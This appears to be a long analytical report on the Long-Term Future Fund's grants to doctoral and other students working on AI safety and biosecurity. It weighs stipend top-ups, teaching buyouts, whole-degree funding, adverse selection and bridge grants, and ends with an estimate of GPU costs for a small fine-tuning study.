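Gleave made his case in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, while explaining a grant to an anonymous doctoral student at Oxford whose stipend was £15,000 a year, or about $21,000. He thought stipends were often very low, especially outside the United States, and expected students in that position to find productive uses for more money. He guessed that an extra $20,000 a year would buy 2 to 8 more hours of productive work a week, at a cost of roughly $50 to $200 an hour.

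He would be very excited to pay $50 for an hour of the median junior AI safety researcher's time. He was still weakly in favour at $100, and leaned against but was uncertain at $200. He said he could easily go four times higher or lower for a particular candidate.

Gleave's figures fit a year of 50 working weeks. Two extra hours a week make 100 hours a year, at $200 each, and eight make 400 hours, at $50 each. Four hours a week works out at $100 an hour, so under his rule a typical student's top-up was worth making if it produced about four extra hours of work a week. The middle of his range, five hours, works out at $80 an hour. If every figure between two and eight hours were equally likely, the grant would have a two in three chance of costing $100 an hour or less.

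The result depends much more on the student's ability than on the number of hours gained. With the fourfold adjustment, the $100 value of an hour could rise to $400 for an outstanding researcher or fall to $25 for a weak one. At $400, a $20,000 grant needs to produce only one extra hour a week. At $25 it needs 16, twice Gleave's most hopeful estimate. The estimate of hours varies by a factor of four and the value of an hour by a factor of sixteen, so a manager could improve the decision more by reading the student's papers than by asking how the student spends the week.

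Gleave also thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that the Oxford student would not move to more relevant work within three years, in which case he would regret the grant. He left this out of the hourly price. If the extra hours have no value in that case, the cost of each useful hour rises by a third, from $100 to $133.

### Does more money produce more hours?

Gleave's estimate of 2 to 8 hours is the weakest part of the argument, and he gave no data for it. A student receives the same top-up whether or not they work longer, so any extra hours have to come from time the money frees up.

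Top-ups are easiest to justify for students with part-time jobs. A student who tutors for five hours a week at $25 an hour earns $6,250 over 50 weeks, so a grant of that size would free 250 hours at $25 each. Paying for household help is less efficient. If a cleaner charges $30 an hour and the student spends a third of the time saved on research, each extra research hour costs $90. A student who already works as much as they can sustain may spend the money on a better flat or a holiday, which might make their existing hours more productive but would add few new ones.

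The hourly calculation leaves out the effects of worrying about money. In the round before the Oxford grant, the fund gave another anonymous doctoral student up to $40,000 to support a career in technical AI safety. Gleave explained in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) that the student's university pay was low enough to interfere with research, leaving the student unable to afford a new laptop and at greater risk of burnout. All the managers supported the grant, and Rohin Shah, an outside AI safety researcher, thought it was clearly above the bar for funding. His main concern, a fairly minor one in his view, was that the student might not work on safety after graduating.

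A student who burns out can lose far more than a few hours a week. With two years left, a student has about 4,000 hours of research to do. If a grant lowered the chance of losing all of that by five percentage points, it would save 200 hours on average, which is as many as Gleave's calculation required a year's top-up to save at $100 an hour. No one knows whether top-ups have an effect of that size, but the possibility is a reason to give priority to students in real difficulty, who may not be the ones with the most ambitious plans for saving time.

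Gleave mentioned dependants but didn't count them either. He thought that if people knew extra funding was available, some who were put off by the financial sacrifice might start a doctorate, especially those later in their careers, who were more likely to have dependants and faced a larger pay cut. That benefit goes to future students, so counting the grant recipient's hours would miss it. Aryeh Englander, an older applicant, needed much more than a top-up. He received $100,000 to make up for lost income when he went half-time at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory to do a doctorate. Bergal and colleagues describe the grant as "quite marginal".

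### More output from the same people

Gleave was willing to pay slightly more for the time of people already in the field. He preferred ten researchers who each produced 1.1 units of research to eleven who each produced 1 unit, although the total was the same, because more communication is needed with each additional person. He also thought that a field's reputation affected who joined later, and that it depended partly on the average reputation of the field's researchers.

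Ten people form 45 pairs and eleven form 55, so adding an eleventh researcher increases the group by 10 per cent and the number of possible conversations by 22 per cent. In practice most researchers talk to only a few of the others, so the real communication burden is smaller. The argument about reputation is harder to test. Applying it could also disadvantage the newcomers a young field needs, because they rarely have a reputation.

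Gleave's example leaves out the cost. Ten per cent more output is equivalent to about four extra hours in a 40-hour week, so a $20,000 top-up would cost about $100 per extra hour. Ten such top-ups would cost $200,000 a year and produce about as much extra work as one more full-time researcher. The fund could support independent researchers for less. In 2022 it gave Garrett Baker $96,000 for twelve months of alignment research and John Wentworth, one of its most admired grantees, $180,000 for a year, according to Bergal and colleagues. At 2,000 hours a year, those grants cost $48 and $90 an hour. A top-up that cost $100 per extra hour was therefore more expensive per hour than Wentworth's grant, while one that cost $50 was about as expensive as a grant to a newer independent researcher.

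There were still good reasons to pay for top-ups. A doctoral student already has a supervisor and a research group, and Gleave doubted that many people did great work alone. The student had also been admitted by a university and persuaded someone else to provide funding. That reduces adverse selection, the tendency of a funder to see mainly the applicants whom other funders turned down. Gleave had hesitated to pay for whole doctorates because of this problem. In 2021 the managers also thought that good people were scarcer than money, which made it sensible to pay existing strong applicants to do more, even at a high price. Evan Hubinger, another manager, wrote in the May 2021 report that he didn't believe AI safety was very short of funding.

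Money was scarce by September 2023, when the funding bar was at its highest, and the managers would probably have refused a purchase that Gleave weakly favoured in 2021. He did not publish revised prices.

His hourly price was never a rule for the whole fund. In a comment on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), one manager explained that he compared grants directly more often than he made explicit estimates. He had a rough idea of a grant that only just deserved funding. If a new request cost three times as much, he would ask whether he preferred one grant like it or three like the borderline one. This avoids guessing a student's hours, but an outsider can't check the answer. A top-up is also hard to compare this way with a very different grant, such as one for a conference.

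Other things being equal, Gleave would rather have funded someone to start a doctorate than topped up a current student's income, because enrolled students were very likely to stay in the field anyway. But he thought the fund rarely had a real chance to change someone's path like this.

### The students who received top-ups

Four of the 34 doctoral grants counted from the payout reports were clearly stipend top-ups or money to save the student time. The Oxford student received $41,869 for the third and fourth years of a doctorate in machine learning with a focus on AI forecasting. The grant renewed an earlier one and came to almost $21,000 a year, about as much as the stipend. The student expected to spend it on home office equipment, a cleaning service, meal replacements to cut down on cooking, and similar items.

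Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, a doctoral student at Cambridge, received $85,530 to improve his research productivity, the largest top-up in the count. Gleave's explanation in the July 2021 report is one of the least detailed, and it refers readers to the general case he had already made. He added that Krasheninnikov's past research showed a clear interest in AI safety and that he had a well-matched supervisor in David Krueger, whose new laboratory the fund was also supporting. He doesn't give the length of the grant or a spending plan. The grant would come to $28,510 a year over three years or $21,383 a year over four, so with time valued at $100 an hour, it would need to produce between four and six extra hours of work a week to cover its cost.

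A much smaller grant went to an anonymous AI governance student who was finishing a doctorate. The student had a low stipend, lived somewhere expensive and needed $8,000 to get through five months. Gleave had heard good things about the student's work from experts and, according to Bergal and colleagues, approved the grant to prevent money problems from holding that work back. The need was specific and temporary, so this grant is easier to justify than a larger one based on a general hope of higher productivity. The fourth top-up went to David Reber, who had also asked for relief from teaching.

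The table shows how much extra work some of these grants would need to produce to cost $100 per extra hour, assuming 50 working weeks a year. It includes Joel Becker, whose grant replaced his teaching pay, and Ondrej Bajgar, whose grant has no stated use. Krasheninnikov is missing because the fund didn't publish the length of his grant.

| Recipient | Grant | Period | Amount per year | Extra hours a week needed |
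|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, Oxford | $41,869 | 2 years | $20,935 | 4.2 |
| Anonymous, AI governance | $8,000 | 5 months | $19,200 | 3.8 |
| David Reber | $20,000 | 9.5 months | $25,263 | 5.1 |
| Joel Becker | $42,000 | 3 years | $14,000 | 2.8 |
| Ondrej Bajgar | $11,579 | 2 years | $5,790 | 1.2 |

Bajgar's grant was one of many small ones. Between January 2022 and March 2023 the fund made ten grants of between $2,305 and $11,579 that it described only as support for a doctorate or a doctoral student. They came to $65,016 in total, less than Krasheninnikov received alone. Some may not have been top-ups. The typical grant was about $6,400. If an hour of work is worth $100, a grant of that size has to produce a total of 64 hours of work to cover its cost, which replacing an unreliable laptop could do.

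Small grants are expensive to assess relative to their size. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager in 2021, thought a typical $20,000 project might take ten hours to evaluate properly. If a manager's time is worth $100 an hour, that adds 5 per cent to the cost of the grant. Ten hours spent on the smallest of the ten student grants would have added 43 per cent. It made sense to assess such requests quickly, and the managers sometimes did. Hubinger mentioned that the bar was lower for an early grant of $3,273 to Reber because the sum was so small, though he didn't give this much weight.

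The managers also gave top-ups to people who were not described as students. They paid an anonymous AI safety researcher $30,000 to free up time, and Hubinger said that many people doing good work spent too little on their own productivity. They paid Adam Shimi, who already had his doctorate, $17,355 when he ran short of money during an earlier grant. Zhang and colleagues describe an anonymous biosecurity researcher who found outside funding for most of a year while the managers were considering the application, and then asked only for the remaining $17,000.

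### One student, several grants

Alexander Turner received three $30,000 grants as a doctoral student, in April 2019, September 2020 and the spring of 2021. He worked on how to stop AI systems from causing unwanted side effects, and later on when and why they would seek power. None of these grants is among the 34, because each was either too early or has a published purpose that doesn't mention a doctorate.

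Turner was studying impact measures, which are ways of scoring how much an AI system's actions change its surroundings so that designers can discourage drastic ones. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the money, thought this research was very unlikely to lead to much progress on the central problems of alignment. In 2019 he relied on other researchers who were excited about it, and without their support he would probably have refused the grant or made it smaller. He was impressed by how Turner worked. Turner had studied many mathematics textbooks, reviewed them publicly on the online forum LessWrong, and started on open problems without waiting to learn everything first. By 2020 Habryka had become more open to the research itself and particularly admired how clearly Turner explained it. In 2021 he saw no need to investigate in much detail again.

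The later grants were larger. Turner received $31,500 in 2022 to supplement a year's fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. In early 2023 the fund gave $115,411 to a team of five that he led, and approved $220,000 for a year of his own full-time research. It committed a total of $456,911 to Turner and his team over about four years. *Year-long stipend for research into shard theory and mechanistic interpretability*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's description of the $220,000 grant, acknowledges that the stipend was on the high side and justifies it by what he could have earned in the private sector. At 2,000 hours a year, the stipend comes to $110 an hour.

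In 2023, Habryka was still not very excited about Turner's chosen directions, but thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner had taken an approach that Habryka considered fruitless, and it had produced more insight than Habryka expected. Habryka argued that it was more important to reward work that showed a funder to be partly wrong than work whose effects the funder was already fairly sure of.

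That is a better argument for top-ups than the cost per extra hour, at least for an unusual student. Three modest grants gave the managers several years of evidence about Turner, and a chance to stop after each one, before they had to decide on $220,000. But Turner is the case one would pick in hindsight, and the fund gave no comparable account of the students whose work had disappointed it. The public explanations also don't show how the three $30,000 grants fitted with his university pay, so outsiders can't work out what they cost per extra hour or whether he would have done the same research without them.

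### Paying for less teaching

The hours a student gains are easier to estimate for a teaching buyout than for a top-up, because the student gives up a job with a known workload. At North Carolina State, 20 hours a week over a 30-week teaching year comes to 600 hours, six times the low end of Gleave's estimate for a top-up.

Joel Becker was a first-year economics student at New York University when he received $42,000 to replace his teaching pay for three years. The fund didn't publish his teaching workload. If it was 600 hours a year, the grant cost about $23 for each hour it freed, or about $47 per hour of research if he spent only half of that time on research. Both figures are below the price at which Gleave was very excited. The purpose line for Becker's grant doesn't mention teaching, so the count put it among those with no stated use. Reclassifying it would bring the total for relief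 from teaching to two grants worth $106,000.

Becker planned to study how accurately experts forecast, including over the long term. Gooen, who assessed the application, thought Becker's questions were better than those in other academic work but his topics fairly standard. The standard topics made it easier to find advisers, though Gooen suspected that the most valuable forecasting research was on other topics. He hoped the doctorate would give Becker the skills and credentials for bolder projects later.

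Daniel Herrmann received a larger grant, $64,000 in October 2022, for a doctorate on embedded agency (the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about) and to free his time from teaching. The fund did not publish its reasons or the period covered. Assuming the same 600 hours a year, each hour would cost $107 if the grant covered one year and $53 if it covered two. The amount may also have included tuition or health insurance that came with the teaching job, which would explain why it was so much higher per year than Becker's.

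Reber also asked for a teaching buyout, but the managers instead gave him $20,000 to spend on saving time over 9.5 months, so that he could read about AI safety and find mentors. Hubinger explained that teaching was likely to be somewhat valuable to Reber at that point in his career, and that the managers weren't sure enough about his research to pay for a full buyout.

The second reason is more convincing, because a buyout replaces teaching with research and its value depends on how good that research is. Herrmann already had a thesis topic that interested AI safety researchers, while Reber was still looking for people to guide him. For a student in Reber's position, more reading time may be useful, but several hundred extra hours of research on an uncertain project may not be worth the lost teaching experience. The first reason distinguishes the cases less clearly, because Becker got his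 buyout when he was only in his first year, when teaching should also have been useful. Different managers assessed the two applications, which may explain part of the difference.

Teaching helps future academics, because explaining a subject exposes gaps in their knowledge and universities look for teaching experience when they hire lecturers. It can also interest undergraduates in AI safety, and the fund paid for some teaching with that aim, including the master's course in Hong Kong. But doctoral students learn very little from marking first-year programming exercises year after year. Habryka regarded university teaching as a distraction for David Manheim, an experienced researcher, and wanted him free to choose his own projects. A single term of relief near the end of a doctorate, when the student has taught for years and has a thesis to finish, would avoid most of Hubinger's objection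 and cost much less than three years of relief. The closest published example is a $10,800 grant in February 2022, described as a scholarship or teaching buyout, which let an anonymous student finish a master's thesis and begin research on AI safety.

A buyout also needs the department's cooperation, both on tuition and health insurance and in finding another teacher. The department can pay the replacement with the salary it saves, so the grant may indirectly provide a job for another student. If the department agrees, a student who teaches every term would probably gain more research time from $20,000 of teaching relief than from $20,000 of extra income. A student on a British studentship usually has no teaching duties to give up, and so can use the money only as a top-up.

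## Funding whole years of a doctorate and bridging gaps

Paying all of a student's fees and living costs is a much bigger commitment than a top-up, and the Long-Term Future Fund's managers were wary of it. Only eight of the doctoral grants counted earlier paid for a year or more of study or for finishing a degree, though these accounted for most of the money. Adam Gleave thought doctorates generally taught research skills well, gave people a valuable credential and often left room for useful research along the way, but he worried about which candidates would need the fund's money.

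### Adverse selection

Gleave explained this worry in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report. Governments, universities, private endowments and supervisors' research grants all pay for doctorates, and most people the fund would have wanted to support could easily get money from one of them. As a result, a disproportionate share of the fund's applicants were people the others had refused.

As an invented example, suppose 200 people want to do a doctorate in AI safety and half of them would become good researchers. A careful fund manager approves 80 of the 100 good candidates and 20 of the others, so four in five grants go to good candidates. Now suppose other funders choose first and pay for 90 of the good candidates and 50 of the others, leaving 10 good candidates and 50 weaker ones to apply to the fund. With the same judgement, the manager approves eight good candidates and ten weaker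 ones, so more than half the grants go to weaker candidates.

A refusal counts against a candidate only if the funder assessed the candidate. If a scholarship is closed to someone because of nationality, or because a university's offer came after the deadline, the scholarship panel never considered the application. In the example, if all 200 people were ineligible for other funding, four in five of the manager's grants would again be good. The fund could therefore reduce the problem by asking why an applicant had no other funding, which usually takes less time than judging a research proposal.

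The argument also assumes that other funders want roughly what the fund wanted. A scholarship panel in computer science may prefer a polished proposal on a familiar topic to one on risks from future AI systems, and the fund would learn little from that panel's rejection. But a panel may also have rejected someone because of a poor reference that the fund would never see. Linchuan Zhang later published examples of projects that the managers had first liked and then refused, often because of what Zhang and colleagues called surprising private information.

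Gleave's other reason for caution applied to strong candidates. He thought that when the fund had paid for a doctorate, it had most often just let the student start sooner, since a talented student without money this year would probably find some next year. His first reason was the risk of funding weak candidates to do doctorates they shouldn't do, so the two together cover most of the people who might apply.

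An earlier start has value, but it can be expensive. If a student who would have won a scholarship next autumn takes $150,000 from the fund and starts now, the fund pays for three years of study and the field gains one extra year of the student's work. The scholarship goes to someone else, probably in an unrelated subject. The fund could pay an independent researcher for a year for less. According to Zhang and colleagues, it was paying Logan Smith, who studied the internal workings of language models, $40,000 every six months. On these figures, a one-year head start costs nearly twice as much as a year of Smith's research, before counting any benefit from the student having a supervisor.

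The case for funding a student is much stronger when they are unlikely to get a scholarship next year either, or when the fund can recover its money if they do.

### Amon Elders and Richard Ngo

Amon Elders, who received $250,000 in 2021, was ineligible for most of the usual sources of funding, so Gleave thought adverse selection mattered much less in his case. His offers from five universities also helped, because academics with good reason to be selective had already chosen him and he lacked only funding.

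Elders had a master's degree with distinction in computer science and machine learning from University College London. He had worked as a machine-learning engineer and spent a year as a research assistant in Genoa, where he was third author of a conference paper. He planned to work with Michael Osborne, a machine-learning professor at Oxford, on robustness, meaning how well an AI system performs in conditions that differ from those it was trained on. Gleave liked the match because Osborne knew the relevant statistics, was interested in the social effects of machine learning and already had another student working on long-term AI safety.

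Elders's plans were still tentative. Gleave could accept a thesis of little use if Elders moved to AI safety after the doctorate, but he thought researchers tended to keep the same research direction, partly because people get hired to do more of what they have already done. Despite this risk, the fund made the grant, which was about 15 per cent of the $1.65 million it awarded in that round.

Richard Ngo's grant was smaller and came a few months earlier, just before the period covered by the count of 34 doctoral grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's November 2020 report lists up to $150,000 for his tuition and living costs during a three-year doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge. Ngo had applied after the university's funding deadline, and without the grant he would have had to wait a year for the next one. Asya Bergal, who evaluated the grant, wrote that he was also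 applying for other funding and would return part of the money if he succeeded.

Bergal supported the grant mainly because of Ngo himself. He had been a research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and would mostly have done engineering if he had stayed. She was excited to let him work full-time on the philosophy of AI. His report was the best account she knew of the argument that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) might threaten humanity. He proposed a thesis examining the comparison between how human intelligence developed and how such an AI might develop. He argued that most beliefs about future AI systems rested on loose analogies of this kind, and Bergal agreed.

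Many scholarships accept only new students, so starting the doctorate might have made Ngo ineligible for the next round after he missed one deadline. Paying only for his first year, at about $50,000, while he competed for a scholarship might have cost less, but it carried that risk. Promising the full amount and asking for a refund gave him enough security to start, and someone else could still pay for part of the degree. However, a student with three years of guaranteed money has less reason to keep applying for scholarships.

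The fund also paid for degrees below the doctorate, where adverse selection works differently. Bergal and colleagues reported a $250,000 grant in late 2021 to Kristaps Zilgalvis, who was living in Belgium, for a four-year undergraduate degree in biology at the University of California, San Diego. Foreign undergraduates find it very hard to get funding in the United States, so his lack of it was weak evidence about his ability. Without the grant, he would have had to save for several years or take out a large loan. Bergal had a good reference from a biosecurity researcher who had worked with him, but was somewhat worried that paying for undergraduate degrees would attract people who only pretended to care about the fund's aims. Doctoral applicants can also fake an interest, but they usually have a thesis or a few papers that the fund manager can check.

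Master's students are somewhere in between, because many master's courses carry no stipend. Evan Hubinger recommended $27,645 to cover Andrei Alexandru's fees for a master's in machine learning at Cambridge. According to his explanation in Bergal and colleagues, he generally favoured most such requests from people who shared the fund's concerns and wanted training or a credential in machine learning. He knew that Alexandru was not yet very knowledgeable or experienced in AI safety, but saw no strongly negative signs. Hubinger's standard was much more relaxed than Gleave's, though the grant was also about a ninth of what Elders received.

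### One year at a time

The two doctoral grants in the count made after April 2023 each covered one year. In July 2023 the fund gave Hunar Batra $66,046 for a year's fees and living costs as a computer science student at Oxford, where she was to build tools that help people do alignment research. In November it gave Cole Wyeth $50,000 for a year at the University of Waterloo. According to Zhang and colleagues, about 66 per cent of Wyeth's grant was for tuition, which left about $17,000 for living costs, so he presumably had some other income. He was working with Marcus Hutter on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, and wanted to extend it to agents that can reason about and change themselves.

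The fund awarded both grants in the months around the peak of its funding bar, so at least some managers thought them better than most of the applications they were refusing. The managers published no reasons. Unlike Elders, both students already had places when they received the awards, and they apparently asked for no more than one year of funding. Funding a single year limits what the fund loses if a student's plans change, but it moves the risk to the student, who has to find the next year's fees while doing the research. If the bar rises, a student on a yearly grant could have to leave the doctorate halfway through.

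The table shows the cost per month of the grants for which the fund published a period.

| Recipient | Grant | Period | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, to complete a dissertation | $139,000 | 25 months | $5,560 |
| Hunar Batra, Oxford | $66,046 | 1 year | $5,504 |
| Richard Ngo, Cambridge | up to $150,000 | 3 years | $4,167 |
| Cole Wyeth, Waterloo | $50,000 | 1 year | $4,167 |
| Toby Bonvoisin, Oxford | $18,000 | 7 months | $2,571 |

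All of these grants cost less per month than the roughly $6,700 the fund was paying Logan Smith, even though most included tuition. Fees probably explain much of the difference between the two Oxford grants, because they vary by subject and between home and international students. The anonymous grant was for work on what limits progress in AI research, and Bergal and colleagues don't say how much of it was for fees. They also list $60,000 for Ross Graham to finish dissertation research on public attitudes to risks of human extinction, without saying how long the grant was meant to last.

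Aryeh Englander's $100,000 grant replaced part of his salary, which almost no ordinary scholarship does. He worked at the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a large research laboratory that works for the American government, and planned to do his doctorate at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. He lacked other funding mainly because funders didn't offer the kind he needed, rather than because they had rejected him, so adverse selection was a smaller concern. Hubinger, who evaluated the application, had other doubts. Englander would do less work at APL, some of which might have been directly useful, and would put a lot of effort into a degree from a university with little name recognition outside APL.

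Hubinger's case for the grant depended on Englander staying at APL afterwards. Hubinger thought APL was quite likely to become important in AI and wanted people there who understood AI safety. Englander had told the fund that he would need a doctorate to lead an AI safety project at APL, that APL respected the university, and that he planned to stay for quite some time. Bergal and colleagues called the grant an investment in his ability to support AI safety there. Much of this case would no longer have held if he had left after two years. The fund had no obvious way to hold him to the plan, and it accepted his assurances.

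### Paying the supervisor

The managers could avoid choosing students by funding someone better placed to choose them. They did this with the grant of up to $200,000 to David Krueger's new group at Cambridge. The grant also paid for computing because the laboratory he was joining was short of it.

Gleave had looked through a list of prospective students and seen several he would have been excited to support. He doubted that the fund would judge them any better than Krueger, who had a strong reason to recruit good people because a supervisor works with each student for years. Krueger could also make quick offers to applicants with short deadlines from competing universities. Britain had limited scholarships for international students, and that year's applicants had missed most of them because Krueger's job offer came after many of the funding deadlines. As in Elders's case, the students lacked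 money because of funding rules and timing.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers also wanted the laboratory to exist. Gleave thought that the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was then the only academic laboratory with a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety. More such laboratories would let students who already cared about safety work on it. Effective altruism had influenced a large fraction of the people in the field, and he hoped new laboratories would also recruit students who had never come across it. He hoped too that they might change the minds of senior researchers nearby, which he regarded as potentially the largest benefit and one of the least certain.

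His most concrete estimate was that graduates of a safety laboratory would each save six months to a year of reading the literature and working out their views after the doctorate. At 2,000 hours a year and the $100 an hour that Gleave was weakly willing to pay for a junior researcher's time, that is worth $100,000 to $200,000 per graduate. Two graduates who stayed in the field would probably repay the $200,000 grant. But if Ngo's $50,000 a year is a fair guide, the grant would cover only four student-years, little more than one doctorate, even if none of it went to computing. The estimate also counts students whom Krueger might have recruited later with other money.

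Gleave didn't want to fund academic laboratories indiscriminately. He thought that most of the best academic research on AI came from about 20 universities, and that the quality of doctoral applicants would drop significantly outside them. He would have been even more excited about a laboratory at Stanford or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but he considered Cambridge good enough.

The main risk was that Krueger could spend the money as he liked, perhaps on a student the fund would not have chosen. Gleave accepted this so that Krueger could move quickly. He also wondered whether supervision would stay scarce, since more senior safety researchers were graduating and many wanted academic posts. If they got them, one more laboratory would matter less. He thought the good the grant could do before then was just enough to justify it.

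The Long-Term Future Fund expected that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would also want to support Krueger, so it arranged to receive the first $120,000 of anything the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave him. For example, if the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $150,000, the Long-Term Future Fund would get $120,000 back, reducing its cost from $200,000 to $80,000, and Krueger would have $230,000 in total.

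Without such an agreement, each funder has a reason to wait for the other to pay, and a supervisor making offers in the spring can't wait. Krueger gained nothing from the second funder's first $120,000, but the students needed answers within weeks, so certainty was probably worth more than the chance of a larger sum later. The arrangement resembles Ngo's promise to return money, except that another funder makes the repayment.

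### Gaps before and during the degree

Bridge funding is easier to justify than funding a whole doctorate. The student usually has money on at least one side of the gap, so someone else has already decided they are worth supporting, and the fund pays for months instead of years.

Toby Bonvoisin had an offer of a DPhil in Oxford's Nuffield Department of Medicine, but it came too late for him to get funding for the first seven months. The fund gave him $18,000 for tuition and living costs during that time. Bergal mentioned that he would otherwise have had to take out a loan or postpone his studies, but didn't say which was likelier. If he would have postponed, the grant let him start his research several months earlier, whereas if he would have borrowed, it spared him a debt and changed his work much less.

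She was not very impressed by the topic, the spread of new respiratory viruses within hospitals, as a way of preventing a global catastrophe. She thought that people starting out in biosecurity should put building skills and credentials ahead of immediate results, so the grant was a bet on what Bonvoisin would do later. She had never met him, so she arranged a call to discuss his motives and plans. His thoughtful answers persuaded her that he would probably go on to work on the long-term future. One call was a reasonable check for so small a grant. Five hours of vetting at $100 an hour would have added less than 3 per cent to the cost.

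Funding gaps during a doctorate often come from a change in the student's plans. In the United States, a student's salary often comes from a particular supervisor's project, so a student who leaves the project can lose that income. Chad DeChant changed supervisors in the final year of his computer science doctorate at Columbia to work on AI agents that accurately report and summarise what they have done. His new supervisor, Daniel Bauer, had no grant that could pay him, and the fund gave DeChant $90,000 to finish.

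Gleave thought the research might plausibly help with long-term AI safety, but Bergal and colleagues report that he gave more weight to DeChant's career. DeChant had taught a course on AI safety, ethics and policy, and hoped to combine technical work with governance. Many of the jobs that suited him required a doctorate. A funder might worry that a final-year student with no income had lost his department's confidence, but DeChant's reason reflected well on him, because he had given up secure funding to work on a topic that the fund cared about. Even so, $90,000 is a lot for bridge funding. A similar request might have been hard to fund two years later, when the managers' list of fictional applications that narrowly missed funding included a student who wanted $100,000 for the last 16 months of a doctorate.

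The anonymous AI governance student who needed $8,000 to get through five months was in a simpler position, because the stipend continued.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Mrinank Sharma, a first-year doctoral student in machine learning at Oxford, $9,798 for living expenses during a break from his studies. A team at Imperial College London had invited him to help estimate the effects of lifting and then reimposing COVID-19 restrictions. Bergal thought the research itself was unlikely to affect the long-term future strongly, but Sharma ran Oxford's AI safety group, and work on COVID-19 was then an unusually effective way to build a reputation in machine learning.

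Normally she would have hesitated to fund this research, because funders interested in the pandemic had better reasons to pay for it. But she knew of none that could do so at short notice, and Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme for COVID-19 research, had paused applications. The opportunity would not have lasted until a university's next scholarship round. Students who interrupt their studies often lose their stipend for that time, so Sharma needed a few thousand dollars to accept without a serious loss of income.

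### Gaps after the degree

When a doctorate ends, the student loses the stipend and often waits months for the next job. The fund supported several people through such gaps, though not all of them had just finished a doctorate and some may never have done one.

The safest of these grants went to people who already had a definite post to go to. In March 2023 the fund gave an anonymous grantee $12,000 for two months' living expenses while they waited to join an American think tank. The employer had already chosen the person and the wait had a definite end, so the managers had little to judge except the amount. Bergal and colleagues gave what they called a "bridge grant" of $27,819 to the historian Thomas Moynihan, who was writing a book about why concern for the long-term future had emerged only recently. It covered six months of his salary until a grant from another funder came through.

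Other recipients were finishing a project or deciding what to do next. Bergal and colleagues list $11,560 for two months to complete an AI governance report and write a related article, and $25,000 for three months of exploring biosecurity projects after a doctorate in virology. The second grant comes to more than $8,000 a month, over three times Bonvoisin's monthly rate, with no job lined up afterwards. The managers set amounts partly by what people could earn elsewhere, and a new graduate could earn more than a new student.

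Adam Shimi had the longest of these gaps. He finished a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and wanted to work on AI alignment at an organisation, but found it hard to get a post during the pandemic. The fund gave him $60,000 for a year of independent research while he looked. Gleave was usually wary of independent research, but made an exception because Shimi already had research experience and Hubinger was giving him about an hour a week of informal advice. Hubinger stayed out of the vote.

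Gleave admired Shimi's review of writing on what it means for an AI system to have goals, and thought that explaining and organising other people's research was neglected. His main concern was Shimi's record in his old field, where his papers had received only six citations, although one had appeared at a leading conference. Adverse selection is a concern here too, because employers have so far not hired an applicant who has no post. The pandemic was an innocent explanation, as a missed deadline is for a student, but a weaker one because other graduates were finding jobs that year.

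A year-long grant can also make research the recipient's job, whereas a two-month bridge grant supports them until they start a job. Shimi was still working independently when he received his later top-up.

### Speed

Most of these students needed a few months' money by a particular date. A yearly competition can't provide that, because its deadline may have passed when the offer arrives and its standard award covers the whole degree. The fund could take an application in any month, pay for exactly seven months, and ask for money back if a scholarship came through. Even when it still worked in rounds, it had made exceptions for urgent cases such as Ngo's.

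A yearly competition still has advantages for funding whole doctorates. Most strong candidates apply there first, so the judges can compare them side by side, and the funder sets aside the money for every year of the award at the start. The fund considered applicants one at a time, after other funders had already chosen from the pool, and in most years it could not know how much money it would have when a student reached the third year. Paying for Elders's doctorate made sense because the competitions were closed to him. To fund a student who had entered them and lost, the fund would have had to trust its own judgement over that of the competition judges.

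The fund's speed also depended on having enough staff and money. In the middle of 2023, when the managers put many approved applications on hold, one applicant complained in the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* that they had applied at the end of April and heard nothing about a decision or a delay, despite emailing twice in four months. The fund apologised for the delay and for missing the emails. Such delays could harm doctoral students more than independent researchers, who could start a project in October instead of June and lose little except time. A student due to start in October could lose their place, and one who had already started might have to borrow or drop out while waiting for an answer.

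The successor fund, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, is also always open. It typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely gives more than $300,000. The grants for Bonvoisin's seven months and Ngo's three years would fall within the typical range, but the $8,000 shortfall would be below it. The fund mainly helps new projects get started, though it also pays for training researchers. It no longer funds biosecurity except where it overlaps with AI, so Bonvoisin's application, for a doctorate on viruses in hospitals, would be outside its scope.

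## Compute, equipment, research costs and travel

A doctoral student with a full stipend may still be unable to afford an experiment. In AI research the main expense is usually time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run large models. Other studies need people to judge a model's answers or collect data, and some students need a better computer or a plane ticket. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for all of these, usually with grants of a few thousand dollars.

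### What a modest study costs

Suppose a student wants to compare four ways of training a language model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. She starts with a freely available model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and trains it further, which is called fine-tuning. Each training run takes ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip widely used in AI research. She runs each method three times because results vary by chance. She also runs ablations, which remove one part of a method to see whether it mattered.

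| Part of the study | Training runs | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Finding settings that work | 30 | 300 |
| Main comparison: four methods, three runs each | 12 | 120 |
| Ablations: six variants, three runs each | 18 | 180 |
| Failed runs, debugging and testing | – | 200 |
| Total | 60 | 800 |

Only the main comparison and the ablations, 300 of the 800 hours, would produce numbers for her paper.

Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists an H100 at $2.73 an hour on one cloud company's marketplace in October 2026, which would bring the study to about $2,200. The median advertised price that month was higher, at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and would bring the study to about $2,800. The older A100 chip was $1.35 an hour on the marketplace, but if each run took twice as long on it, the total would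 hardly change. Waiting for prices to fall wouldn't have helped her much either, because H100 rents were still rising in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

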